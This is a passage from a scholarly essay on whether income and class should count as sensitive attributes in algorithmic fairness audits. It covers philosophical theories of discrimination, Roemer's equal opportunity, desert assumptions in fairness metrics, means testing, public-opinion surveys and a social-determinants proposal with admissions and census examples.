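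Khaitan also requires that the characteristic be either immutable or a choice of fundamental value. Race would qualify as immutable and religion as a valued choice. Low income is neither, since people get raises and lose jobs, and few regard being poor as a commitment that gives their life meaning. De Schutter accepts that poverty is not a fixed identity, but replies that it is a trap people find hard to escape. Low income would then qualify only if "immutable" can mean "very hard to change". Class background is immutable even in the strict sense, because nobody can change what their parents did for a living.

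Failing the immutability test may not matter much, because the test itself has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections by the philosopher Bernard Boxill. Blind people cannot choose to see, but it is not unjust to refuse them a driving licence. And if scientists invented a drug that changed skin colour, racial discrimination would still be wrong. Foran (2022), in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination*, drops both immutability and group disadvantage as necessary conditions, and asks instead whether a characteristic is generally morally irrelevant and whether it is socially salient in a way that attracts attitudes of inequality. Poverty clearly attracts such attitudes. It is harder to say whether income is "generally" irrelevant, since it has no bearing on a person's worth but matters for taxes, benefits and what someone can afford.

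The philosopher Deborah Hellman looks at the act rather than the group. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. An act demeans someone only if it expresses that they have lower moral status and the person doing it has enough power for this to count. What the act expresses depends on the culture, not on the person's intent. Hellman thinks an employer who makes women wear cosmetics demeans them even if the employer means well.

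Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen apply this to two homeless shoppers. One cannot buy something because he has no money, and the shopkeeper expresses nothing about his status by charging the normal price. The other has the money, but the shopkeeper keeps him out on the assumption that homeless people can't pay, which is demeaning. The same distinction applies to a French case in De Schutter's report, in which a school canteen served a different meal to children whose parents had not paid. The school was entitled to its money, but it tried to collect the debt by singling out the children.

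Hellman's account therefore cannot settle whether income belongs on a list of protected attributes, because using the same attribute may demean people in one decision and not in another. The account is also hard to turn into a statistic, because a gap in approval rates does not show what a refusal expresses, and it is not obvious that a credit model expresses anything. More generally, Lippert-Rasmussen finds that the main accounts of wrongful discrimination, which appeal to harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain the standard cases.

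Thomsen (2011), in *But some groups are more equal than others*, denies that discrimination requires a particular kind of group. In Thomsen's example, someone who loses a job over a three-syllable name has lost as much as someone who loses it over religion. Thomsen considers two ways to defend a list of protected groups. Immutability would include too many attributes, such as the sum of the digits in a person's year of birth, and would exclude a religious convert who could convert back. Social salience is a stronger defence, because repeated mistreatment does additional harm. One employer who insists on red hair barely affects a brunette's prospects, whereas many employers who reject the same group can ruin its members' chances and discourage them from trying. But this is a difference of degree, and an unusual act against a vulnerable person can do more harm than a routine act of racism.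 Thomsen sees no good argument for a threshold below which the harm stops being discrimination.

If Thomsen is right, low income qualifies, but so does every other attribute. The important question is then whether the treatment was wrong, and we can't tell that from the attribute alone. Critics reply that the concept of discrimination then adds little to an explanation of why the treatment was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thief who robs you rather than your neighbour because you take fewer precautions. The thief has distinguished between two people, but that isn't why the theft is wrong.

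Thomsen does accept that salient groups deserve more attention in practice, because that is where wrongful treatment is most common and does most damage. For an auditor, who has a limited budget, this practical point matters more than the conceptual one. It suggests a list that follows the evidence of mistreatment and changes when the evidence does, which is a sensible way to read "potential for discrimination". The result will depend on which economic attribute the auditor has in mind. Here is how four of them plausibly fare on the criteria that can be applied to an attribute rather than to a single act:

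| Attribute | Socially salient | Lasting group disadvantage | Immutable or a valued choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below the median this year | Mostly not | For some members | No |
| Receipt of benefits | Yes, where others know about it | For many members | No |
| Homelessness | Yes | Usually | No |
| Working-class parents | Often, through accent and manner | On average | Immutable |

The attribute that datasets most often contain, income in a single year, does worst.

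### Dilution

The legal scholar Owen Fiss worried in 1974 about a "proliferation of the protectorate", a steady growth in the number of protected groups. Foran uses the phrase for more recent demands to add parental status, political affiliation, physical appearance, weight and genetic identity. The worry is that the word "discrimination" will lose its force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people developed the concept because so many of the great injustices in history were done to people as members of a despised group. If a lender's treatment of people with three-syllable names is also called discrimination, readers may take the word less seriously.

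Counting every attribute with potential for discrimination could make fairness audits less reliable. An auditor who tests 100 features with no real disparity at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms. A company could also hide a bad result for one group in a long table of good results for groups that nobody mistreats.

Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that protecting women and religious minorities did not weaken protection for Black Americans, although Fiss had feared it would. They do not measure this, so their reply casts doubt on the objection but does not refute it. They also argue that poverty and race are too closely linked to be competing grounds. Atrey (2018), in *The intersectional case of poverty in discrimination law*, supports this with cases from Canada, South Africa and India, and describes poverty discrimination as combining material loss,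 stigma and exclusion with grounds such as race, sex and disability. In one South African case that De Schutter cites, the Constitutional Court found that excluding domestic workers from compensation for workplace injuries discriminated by race, class and gender together. An auditor without data on economic position could not have examined that combination.

These replies work for poverty because there is evidence that people mistreat the poor, but they would not work for syllables. The dilution objection is therefore a good reason to ask for evidence before adding an attribute, but not to leave out poverty.

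A harder version of the objection applies to class in particular. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, whom Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen quote, observes that "almost everything has a disparate impact based on class". Employers who value unpaid internships or prestigious universities, for example, favour applicants from richer families. If the law banned indirect discrimination by class, employers would have to justify nearly everything they do. Steuwer and Lippert-Rasmussen consider making employers bear the cost, giving up on the ban, or relaxing the standard of justification for every protected group, and find none of these responses satisfactory. But they also ask why people should get less protection from class disadvantage because it is so widespread.

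This problem is serious for a legislator but less so for a researcher. A statute that covers income exposes companies to lawsuits, whereas a study that treats income as the sensitive attribute only reports a gap. Even if most credit models show a large gap by income, an auditor can compare the sizes of the gaps and ask which ones the lenders can explain. The problem becomes serious for the researcher too if they demand that the gap be zero.

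### Why methods for race may not suit income

Wang objects to adding attributes automatically, but does not object to testing more of them. Adding an overlooked group to an existing test can bring that group attention it would otherwise not get, and Wang lists class differences among what researchers miss when they default to race and gender. Wang's best example of the automatic approach is a benchmark whose developers collected 16 stereotypes, such as the idea that women should not work in science, and applied every stereotype to every group. The benchmark treats "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual one is closer to the opposite. A developer who added "poor people" to its list of groups would get the same 16 stereotypes about them, few of which would have much to do with laziness or broken commitments.

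Wang asks researchers to say why discrimination on a given attribute would be harmful in the setting they study. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, Wang would look at gender, race, age and learning ability, and might leave out sexual orientation and marital status. Choosing attributes this way also keeps the number of groups manageable, which partly answers the dilution objection. Wang does not analyse income, but several of the differences Wang describes between race, gender and age cause problems when an auditor uses income as *A*.

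Income is continuous, for a start. Researchers often cut age into arbitrary bands, and Wang criticises an evaluation of language models that compared people over 60 with younger people when US employment law protects workers from 40. With age, at least, the auditor can borrow the statute's line. Income rarely comes with one. An auditor could avoid bands by requiring the same approval rate at every income:

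P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is the same for every income *a*

But this condition would require a bank to approve people with no income as often as people with a high income. It makes sense for admission to a state school but very little sense for a mortgage. When income is divided into two broad groups, the requirement is easier to overlook because the formula looks the same as it does for race.

Income also changes, and less predictably than age. An equal opportunity test compares applicants who would repay, but the bank may not learn for years who repaid. A borrower who had a high income when she applied may since have lost her job and defaulted. If the auditor uses her current income, she counts as a low-income borrower who defaulted, although the bank approved her as a high-income one. The auditor should therefore normally use income at the date of the decision.

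In hiring, the decision can change an applicant's income. Suppose an auditor takes applicants' incomes from tax records for the year after they applied. The rejected applicants will tend to have lower incomes because they didn't get the job, so the employer will appear to have discriminated against the poor even if it chose at random. Rejecting someone does not change their race, so a researcher who has only worked with race may not think to check for this.

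Missing labels are another difficulty. Wang describes a method that estimates race from surnames and addresses, and statisticians have worked out how to measure its error. That measurement doesn't show how well a postal code predicts income, so an auditor who guesses income from addresses needs a separate check against real salaries. Low-income people are also a mixed group, and an average can hide harm to some of them, as Wang points out in the case of disability. If a lender is generous to medical students and harsh to people who have been poor for years, the two may cancel out in a single low-income approval rate.

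People often share their income, unlike their age or race. A woman with no salary whose husband earns $120,000 is in the lowest group by personal income but probably in a high one by household income. If the auditor uses personal income, the low group will contain more women, and part of any gap between income groups may really be a gap between the sexes. Household income avoids that, but the auditor then has to consider how many people live on it. One common adjustment divides the total by the square root of the number of people, so $60,000 counts as $60,000 for someone who lives alone and $30,000 for a family of four. With a cutoff of $40,000, an auditor who makes this adjustment would classify that family as poor, and one who doesn't would not.

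## The view that income is a legitimate reason for decisions

Someone can accept all the evidence of prejudice against poor people and still think a bank should ask applicants what they earn. On this view, income differs from race because lenders and others often have good reasons to use it, so a statistic designed for race may flag fair decisions when applied to income. The view rests on four independent arguments: that income is relevant to these decisions, that people are partly responsible for their income, that taxes are a better way to help the poor, and that some kinds of help depend on using income.

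### Relevance

Most borrowers repay loans out of their income, so a lender who ignored it would approve some people who could not keep up the payments. That would harm the lender and also the borrowers, who could lose their homes. US law therefore requires mortgage lenders to consider a borrower's income or assets before lending.

In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study in which participants assessed a credit model, four participants thought a fair decision was one based on whether the applicant could afford the loan. Two of them added that everyone should go through the same evaluation. Most participants saw fairness differently, and 26 judged the model by its outcomes for the groups or features they wanted to protect.

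A correlation between income and default is not enough to justify using income in lending decisions. Race may also correlate with default, and the law forbids lenders to use it however well it predicts. A defender can answer that low income directly causes missed payments, whereas race does not. This is a good answer, but it only justifies using income in decisions where income plays that causal role. A low income does not make someone a worse candidate for a job, or a worse tenant if the rent is low enough.

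Even in lending, income matters only in relation to the size of the loan. Suppose one applicant earns $2,500 a month and wants a loan with monthly repayments of $250, while another earns $8,000 and wants one with repayments of $2,400. The first would spend 10% of her income on the loan and the second 30%. A model that ranked applicants by income alone would still rank the second applicant higher.

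The relevance of income also justifies only its use as an input. A bank can use salaries while an auditor checks whether, among applicants who would repay, those with low incomes get loans as often as the rest. A gap wouldn't prove that the bank had misused income, because if low earners default more often, even an accurate risk score will put a larger share of the reliable ones below the cutoff. But the auditor would learn how many creditworthy people the bank turns away, and the bank could then look for better evidence about them, such as a record of paying rent on time. Forcing the gap to zero is harder to defend, because it can cost the lender money.

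### Responsibility

One argument for this view is that income depends partly on people's choices. Suppose two sisters grow up in the same house and go to the same school, and one becomes an accountant while the other works part-time so that she can paint. Few people would call the difference in their incomes unjust, and if the painter gets a smaller mortgage, that seems to follow from a choice she was free to make. A racial gap can't be defended this way, because nobody chooses their race.

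This view has probably influenced research. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* argues that property is the only formally protected attribute that people associate with merit and the ability to change one's position, and that this association discourages researchers from correcting gaps between richer and poorer people, or even measuring them.

But the sisters are an unusual case, because they had the same start. Most differences in income reflect both choices and advantages, which are hard to separate, and the responsibility argument applies only to the choices.

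### Roemer's account of equal opportunity

In *Equality of opportunity*, the economist John Roemer (2002) builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that people are responsible for their preferences but not for the resources they start with. Roemer divides the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, effort and policy. *Circumstances* are the influences for which society does not hold the person responsible, such as their parents' social class, and *effort* covers the actions for which it does. People with the same circumstances form a *type*. For Roemer, opportunities are equal when, as far as possible, people's outcomes depend only on their effort.

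But circumstances also influence effort. If schools in poor areas are bad, more pupils there will leave early, and we would be blaming them for their schools if we measured their effort by their years of education. Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their own type. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 among people from advantaged families, and from 0.25 to 1.25 among people from disadvantaged ones. An effort of 1.25 puts someone at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer concludes that the disadvantaged person tried very hard and the advantaged person did not.

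We can write *v*(*t*, *r*) for the outcome, such as a wage, of people of type *t* at rank *r*. Equal opportunity requires that

*v*(*t*, *r*) is the same for every type *t*, at each rank *r*

Usually no policy can achieve this at every rank at once, so Roemer looks for the policy that comes closest, which is the one that maximises

∫₀¹ minₜ *v*(*t*, *r*) d*r*

This formula takes the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank and averages those outcomes over all the ranks. In an invented case with two ranks, people from poor families earn $20,000 at the lower rank and $40,000 at the higher, while people from rich families earn $40,000 and $70,000. The worst outcomes are $20,000 and $40,000, which average $30,000. If more spending on schools in poor areas raised the first group's wages to $26,000 and $46,000, the average would rise to $36,000. Roemer would prefer that policy even if people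 from rich families then earned slightly less.

Roemer acknowledges some of the method's weaknesses. It counts every difference within a type as effort, including differences due to luck. If a researcher records only the parents' social class, the effects of talent, sex and race also count as effort. Roemer calls this a politically conservative assumption, because it overstates the role of effort and so understates how much compensation disadvantaged people should receive. David Jenkins objects that the model assumes we can compare the effort of people in radically unequal circumstances. Some researchers prefer to measure effort directly, for example by working hours, as in the fairness metric Socio-Economic Parity.

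These problems are at least as serious for the responsibility argument. Anyone who says that people deserve the consequences of their incomes also needs to know how much of a person's income comes from effort, and a salary figure does not show this. A bank that uses salaries holds applicants responsible for their parents' social class as well as for their own choices.

Roemer's account is more useful for scholarships than for loans, though. A scholarship committee could reasonably prefer a candidate who ranks high among people from poor families to a more advantaged one with slightly better grades. But a bank needs its loans repaid, and a high rank within her type does not give an applicant the money to repay one. The account is therefore a strong reply to the claim that people deserve to be refused, but it does not answer the relevance argument.

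### What fairness metrics assume about desert

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, show that common fairness metrics contain assumptions about responsibility. They separate the features for which a person can acceptably be held accountable from the person's other features. They define a person's *advantage* as what the person receives from a model minus what the person should receive based on the first set of features alone, so it can be negative. They call a model fair if people who deserve the same have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their other features.

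Theories of equal opportunity differ on who deserves the same prospects. Heidari and colleagues use two of these theories and illustrate them with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects. If years of education stand for effort, Alice and Bob should then have equal chances of the job. A *luck egalitarian* like Roemer would compare how applicants rank within their own sex. Alice is the more educated of the two women and Ben the more educated of the two men, so Alice and Ben should have equal chances, and Alice may get a better job than Bob.

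For equalised odds, the derivation takes two steps. Assume that applicants deserve a loan exactly when they would repay, so that what they deserve is *Y*. What they receive is the decision *D*, and their advantage is *D* − *Y*. The Rawlsian condition is that *D* − *Y* has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same *Y*:

P(*D* − *Y* = *u* | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*D* − *Y* = *u* | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for every *u* and *y*

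Since *Y* is fixed at *y* on both sides, only *D* can vary, so the condition reduces to equalised odds. If we assume instead that everyone deserves the same, nothing needs to be held fixed, and the condition becomes demographic parity. The same method gives two other metrics. *Equal accuracy* requires the model to be wrong equally often in each group. *Predictive value parity* requires the share of people who repay to be the same in each group, both among those the bank approves and among those it refuses.

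| Metric | What a person deserves | What a person receives | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | The prediction | The true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

Some of these assumptions look odd when stated explicitly. Equal accuracy counts wrongly granting a loan and wrongly refusing one as equal errors. Equalised odds treats a borrower who defaults after her factory closes as someone who deserved to be refused. Heidari and colleagues warn that true outcomes may result from past injustice, so researchers should examine the assumption before they use the metric. They also reinterpret the proofs that a model generally can't satisfy both equalised odds and predictive value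 parity. On their reading, the two metrics conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what people deserve.

The framework shows why researchers who agree about the mathematics can disagree about income. If we hold people accountable for their incomes and nothing else, people with the same income deserve the same treatment, and the Rawlsian condition requires a bank to approve women and men at the same rate within each income level. This is conditional demographic parity, with income as the explanation of any remaining gap. If income is a circumstance, it defines the groups instead, and the bank has to give low and high earners the same prospects. This choice comes before any calculation, and Heidari and colleagues leave it to experts in each domain and the people affected. They give social class at birth as an example of a circumstance, and education and job-related experience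 as examples of features for which an employer may hold people accountable.

### Parents' income and one's own earnings

"Income" in a dataset can mean the income of a child's parents or an adult's own earnings. The responsibility argument fails completely in the first case, because children are not responsible for how much their parents earn. The Dutch teachers who recommended lower levels of secondary school to low-income pupils therefore could not justify this by the pupils' effort, particularly because the comparison took account of test results.

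University applicants fall somewhere in between, since the income on their forms is usually their parents', but their grades partly reflect their own work. Roemer, in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, discusses an "age of moral consent", the idea that society should hold people responsible for their effort only from a certain age and treat whatever they did earlier as part of their circumstances. If that age were 18, a university would have to treat even an applicant's school grades as partly a matter of circumstance.

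The responsibility argument is strongest for an adult's earnings, but childhood still affects them. Someone who left a bad school at 16 may earn little at 40, despite decades of hard work. Illness, caring for a relative and the closure of a local employer also reduce income without any lack of effort. Conversely, someone with a large inheritance may have a high investment income without ever having worked. The argument is weaker still for wealth, because a lender usually sees the same deposit whether the applicant saved it from wages or received it from her parents.

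A researcher can therefore reasonably class parental income as a circumstance in a study of school admissions and treat adult earnings as a mixed case in a study of lending. Classifying every variable called "income" the same way would be a mistake.

### Taxes and transfers

According to the division-of-labour argument, society should help poor people, but banks and employers are the wrong ones to do it. The legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (1994) give the standard version in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. They compare the income tax, in which they include payments to the poor, with legal rules that favour poor people in particular disputes.

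In their example, high earners pay 30% of their income in tax, and the government wants to transfer another 1% to the poor. It could adopt a less efficient legal rule that favours the poor, or keep the most efficient rule and raise the tax to 31%. High earners keep 69 cents of each extra dollar either way, so both methods discourage work equally. Only the legal rule also wastes resources in the activity it regulates. For instance, if courts charged rich people more for the accidents they cause, the rich would take too much care and the poor too little. In one hypothetical calculation, this wastes $250 per person, which the government could save and distribute by using the tax instead.

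Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning extends to fairness constraints, though they do not discuss them. Suppose a regulator makes a bank approve low-income applicants as often as everyone else. Some of the extra borrowers default, and the bank raises its interest rates to cover the losses. Better-off borrowers then pay a hidden tax, and the people the rule was meant to help may end up with ruined credit records. A tax-funded payment would avoid the bad loans and also reach poor people who never apply for a loan, just as transfers reach poor people who never go to court.

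One objection is that legislatures may not redistribute enough. Kaplow and Shavell answer that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing. That seems right about courts, and it would also apply to a large, compulsory fairness constraint. Some economists also dispute the main result, arguing that combining legal rules with taxes can sometimes redistribute more efficiently than taxes alone.

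Kaplow and Shavell state a more important limit in a footnote, where they say that their argument concerns the overall distribution of income and not what people are entitled to because they deserve it. If a bank uses a crude rule about low earners to refuse a woman who would have repaid her loan, a tax credit doesn't answer her complaint. Correcting the mistake need not be inefficient either, since the bank would gain a profitable customer. The argument is therefore a strong one against making banks lend to people who can't repay, but it gives little reason not to find and correct bad refusals.

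This view even gives some support to audits by income. Kaplow and Shavell think economists should still study how legal rules affect rich and poor, because those who set taxes need to know about effects that would not appear in income statistics. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to compensate low earners for expensive credit needs someone to measure how much more they pay.

### Means testing

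Some programmes have to check people's incomes to decide whom to help, such as university application fee waivers for poor families, housing benefits, and legal aid reserved for clients who cannot afford a lawyer. If a law banned every use of income, these programmes would have to help everyone or no one.

Demographic parity would be nearly as harmful. Suppose a university can afford 200 fee waivers for 1,000 applicants, 400 of them from poor families. Parity would require it to waive the fee for 20% of each group, so 80 waivers would go to poor applicants and 120 to the other 600.

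Roemer would object to such a result too. The policy that equalises opportunities for wages would probably spend more per pupil in poor neighbourhoods, which requires the government to know where poor people live. People who see parental income as a circumstance therefore have as much reason to defend means testing as people who see income as earned.

This argument is decisive against a general ban on using income, but few researchers have proposed one. A law can limit its protection to disadvantaged people, as the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission recommends, or exempt programmes that help them. In research, an auditor can choose a metric that suits the programme's purpose.

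Equal opportunity is closer to what the auditor needs, but if *Y* = 1 means that a family qualifies for the waiver, no high-income family has *Y* = 1, so the auditor has no approval rate to compare for that group. One solution is to compare income groups among the families who qualify. If the limit is $40,000, the auditor could check whether families on $10,000 receive the waiver as often as families on $35,000. They might not, for example because the university asks for tax documents that the poorest families don't have. Only a comparison by income would show that a means test is failing the poorest people it was designed for.

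### What the public thinks

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people in the United States which information is fair to use in COMPAS, a commercial tool that helps judges decide whom to release on bail before trial. Participants rated ten types of information on a seven-point scale. The researchers recruited 196 of them from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the other 380 roughly matched the US population.

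Income was not one of the ten features in the survey. The closest was the stability of a defendant's job and living situation, for which the survey included an example question about trouble paying bills. In the Mechanical Turk group, 62% thought it fair to use this feature and 29% thought it unfair. In the same group, 95% thought it fair to use current charges, 30% the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood, and 21% education and behaviour at school.

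The participants also rated each feature on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, reliable or private. Relevance had by far the largest effect. The odds that someone would call a feature fair rose by a factor of 2.47 with each extra point for relevance, compared with 1.18 for whether a person could change the feature by choice. This suggests that the relevance argument persuades people more than the responsibility argument, at least about bail. Whether a feature led to worse results for legally protected groups had no statistically significant effect.

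In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked 1,095 US adults how fair it was for a lender and a car insurer to use various kinds of personal data, including income, and told them that each kind helped to predict missed payments or insurance claims. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair), respondents gave income an average of 3.58 for lending but only 2.37 for car insurance. For lending, on-time rent payments averaged 3.97 and race averaged 1.86. The gap between the two scores for income is good evidence that people think the fairness of using it depends on the decision.

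The respondents' explanations fit this pattern. Kiviat found that those who approved of a kind of data usually saw a logical link between it and the outcome. Fewer were persuaded by a statistical link. Those who disapproved often complained that the data lumped together people who deserved different treatment. One pointed out that someone who drives at night "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". Others mentioned things outside a person's control, such as medical bills that damage a credit score. The complaint about lumping people together also applies to low income, since a student, a carer and someone who refuses to work may all have one.

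*Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey from the Netherlands, in which 999 people rated the fairness of insurance practices, also on a five-point scale. They gave an average of about 2.2 to a life insurer charging more in poor neighbourhoods because poorer people die earlier and so pay premiums for fewer years. Another question described a burglary insurer that charges more where there are more burglaries, which means poorer people pay more on average. This scored about 1.8, even though burglary risk is plainly relevant to burglary insurance.

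Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues conclude that people find it unfair when the poor pay more. The survey supports this less firmly than it appears to, because respondents gave a similar score, about 2.1, to a car insurer that used postal codes, in a question that did not mention poverty. They may simply dislike prices that depend on where someone lives. The survey allows a closer comparison for migration. When the life insurance question added that people with a migration background would pay more on average, the score fell from about 2.2 to 2.0. Some respondents apparently saw this effect as an additional wrong.

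Surveys like these can show a lender which practices customers will resent and can test claims about what "everyone" considers fair, but they can't show that the majority is right. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people reasoned similarly when judging a feature's fairness from its properties, but they do not claim that this shared reasoning is "objectively true", and they expect it to vary between societies. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that many people's dislike of taxes is not a reason to abolish them. People who call a cheap insurance policy unfair may also still buy it.

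The larger problem for fairness research is that these three surveys mostly covered inputs and prices. Someone who thinks a bank may fairly use income might still want an auditor to check how many reliable low-income borrowers the bank refuses, but none of the surveys covered such checks.

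## Views that do without a list of personal attributes

The views so far all start with a list of personal attributes and differ on whether income belongs on it. Two unrelated proposals are meant to avoid that argument. Under the first, researchers measure the conditions of places and institutions, such as a school's funding, as well as comparing groups of people. The second protects so many groups at once that nobody has to pick a few in advance.

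### What counts as a social determinant

The proposal about places comes from *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a position paper by Tang and colleagues from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It addresses *structural injustice*, in which institutions, social practices or surroundings reinforce earlier injustices, and which can continue after the prejudice that started it has faded. Comparing people by race will not reveal the disadvantage that Black and white children share at the same underfunded school. It also leaves out the very different conditions that two Black women may face in different neighbourhoods.

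Tang and colleagues define a sensitive attribute as an intrinsic feature of a person that law, ethics or social norms recognise as deserving protection. This is narrower than a definition that counts any feature as sensitive once an auditor compares people by it. A *social determinant* must meet three conditions. It must describe a context, such as a neighbourhood, school or jurisdiction, and have the same value for everyone there. Social forces, such as how governments allocate money, must explain much of the difference between contexts. If a researcher calculates it by aggregating over individuals, the boundaries of the context must not depend on the characteristics being measured.

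Their own examples show how the conditions work:

| Variable | Describes a context | Shaped by social forces | Independent boundaries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | No | – | – | Sensitive attribute |
| Postcode | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| Racial make-up of a redlined district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for a sensitive attribute |
| Racial make-up of a postcode area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
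| School funding per pupil in a postcode area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |

A postcode fails because it is only a label. It can indicate real conditions, such as bad air or poor schools, but a government can spend more on those schools and cannot improve the postcode itself. US postcodes follow mail routes, while the redlined districts come from maps that a US federal agency drew in the 1930s, partly according to residents' race, so their boundaries already reflect what a researcher would be measuring.

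An individual's income is not in the table. Neighbours can earn different amounts, so it fails the first condition and is not a social determinant. It does not fit the definition of a sensitive attribute well either, since it is not intrinsic to a person and few laws that bind private companies protect it. The median income of a postcode area, however, seems to meet all three conditions, so it would count under this proposal. If a cleaner earns $22,000 in a district where the median is $95,000, an audit by area will group her with her well-paid neighbours.

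### The college admissions model

Tang and colleagues use a mathematical model of college admissions to argue that a remedy based on race alone can create new injustice. In the model, a college has fewer places than applicants. Each applicant lives in either a rich or a poor region and belongs to either an underrepresented minority or the majority. Minority applicants are fewer overall and more concentrated in the poor region. Academic preparedness depends only on region, so minority and majority applicants from the same region have the same distribution of scores, and scores are generally higher in the rich region. The college reserves a larger share of its places for minority applicants than their share of the applicant pool.

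In a hypothetical case, 2,000 people apply for 200 places at a college. The minority's proportional share would be 40 places, but the college reserves 72.

| | Poor region | Rich region | Places | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 300 | 100 | 72 | 18% |
| Majority applicants | 300 | 1,300 | 128 | 8% |

In the proof, the college admits the same share of a racial group from both regions. A majority applicant from the poor region then needs a score in that region's top 8%, while a minority applicant from the rich region needs one in the rich region's top 18%. Which score is higher depends on how much scores differ between the regions. Suppose 12% of applicants in the rich region reach the score that marks the poor region's top 8%. The rich region's top-18% cutoff is then lower than that score, so the majority applicant needs a higher score than the minority applicant.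 If 25% reach it, the minority applicant needs the higher score.

We can write *R*(*s*) and *P*(*s*) for the shares of applicants in the rich and poor regions who score at least *s*. The majority applicant from the poor region is certain to face the higher cutoff if

*R*(*s*) / *P*(*s*) < 18% / 8% = 2.25, for every score *s*

A larger quota raises the number on the right, which makes this outcome harder to avoid. Greater equality between the regions has the same effect, since it lowers the ratio on the left towards 1. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox because the remedy becomes more likely to harm disadvantaged majority applicants as structural injustice declines.

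The paradox depends on the college admitting equal shares from both regions, which they do not list among their assumptions. A racial quota does not require this, because it fixes how many minority applicants the college admits but not how many come from each region. Admitting equal shares already gives applicants from the poor region a lower cutoff than others of their race, and this allowance grows with the gap between the regions. A college with only a racial quota would more plausibly rank all minority applicants together and all majority applicants together, with one cutoff for each group. Majority applicants would then face the higher cutoff however unequal the regions were, because more of them come from the rich region and the college admits a smaller share of them. This removes the paradox, though the less surprising finding that a racial quota can favour a better-off minority applicant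 over a worse-off majority one still holds.

That finding depends on the assumption that race makes no difference within a region. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out, for example, discrimination inside a school. If teachers in the rich region expect less of minority pupils and their scores drop as a result, a lower cutoff for those pupils may be reasonable compensation.

US colleges could not use this quota, because the Supreme Court ruled out racial quotas in 1978 and race-conscious admissions in general in 2023. Tang and colleagues also model a race-neutral alternative, the top-percentage plan. Texas, for instance, guarantees places at its public university to pupils in the top 10% of their high school class. If the college in the invented case took the top 10% from each region, it would admit 60 people from the poor region, half of them from the minority, and 140 from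 the rich one. Such a plan helps applicants from poor areas without using anyone's race or income, but it also helps rich families who live there.

### Evidence from census and medical records

Researchers usually measure the disadvantage of a place with an index. The Area Deprivation Index ranks US neighbourhoods by socio-economic disadvantage, and the Child Opportunity Index scores the local resources that matter for children's development. Tang and colleagues linked the Area Deprivation Index to 2023 census records from California, divided into areas of at least 100,000 people. African American women had a median annual income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived.

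Race and sex together clearly leave much of the variation in income unexplained. But the figures are weak evidence that the areas cause that variation. The index is partly based on residents' incomes, so incomes should be lower in areas that score as more deprived. People who earn little also tend to move to places they can afford.

A second test, on census data, is more informative about fairness metrics. Tang and colleagues trained models to predict people's incomes, with and without the deprivation index as an input, and then imposed demographic parity by race. Across six models, the racial gap in favourable predictions fell from 11.5–14.8 percentage points to 1.2–2.5. But the nearly equal overall rates hid larger gaps within some areas. In five of the six models, the gap was largest in the most deprived areas, where it ranged from 9.4 to 17.6 points.

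Adding the index as an input did not reliably help. With logistic regression, a simple standard model, the gap in the most deprived areas was 11.1 points without the index and 17.6 with it. Knowing that a developer gave a model information about deprivation is therefore not enough to tell an auditor how the model works in deprived areas, and the auditor has to compare results across areas.

The medical study used about 54,000 breast screening records from some 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system that uses the same screening guideline at all its sites. Tang and colleagues compared white women in the least deprived quarter of the index's range with white women in the most deprived quarter. Women in the most deprived quarter had their first screening more than three years later on average, and nearly five years later at the median. Poor transport or a lack of nearby clinics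 could explain this. The women's own incomes could too, since a woman who can't take unpaid time off may delay a scan wherever she lives, but individual income is not among the variables the study describes.

Tang and colleagues then simulated what would happen if women in the poor region were screened at the ages typical of the rich one. They created 100,000 artificial people per region, assigned cancers using national rates by age, and allocated 10,000 screenings. When all of these went to the poor region, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7%. The simulation counts a detection as early if the first screening comes no later than the cancer, so earlier screening was bound to do better. It roughly estimates the benefit but does not show whether better transport or more clinics would bring women in sooner, and they make no causal claim about this.

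### Whether a place is just another attribute

One objection is that researchers could treat area deprivation as another sensitive attribute and keep their existing methods. This works mathematically. Tang and colleagues themselves suggest a metric called Social Determinant Parity, which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation as demographic parity compares them across races. An auditor can compute it by letting *A* stand for the deprivation of the applicant's area.

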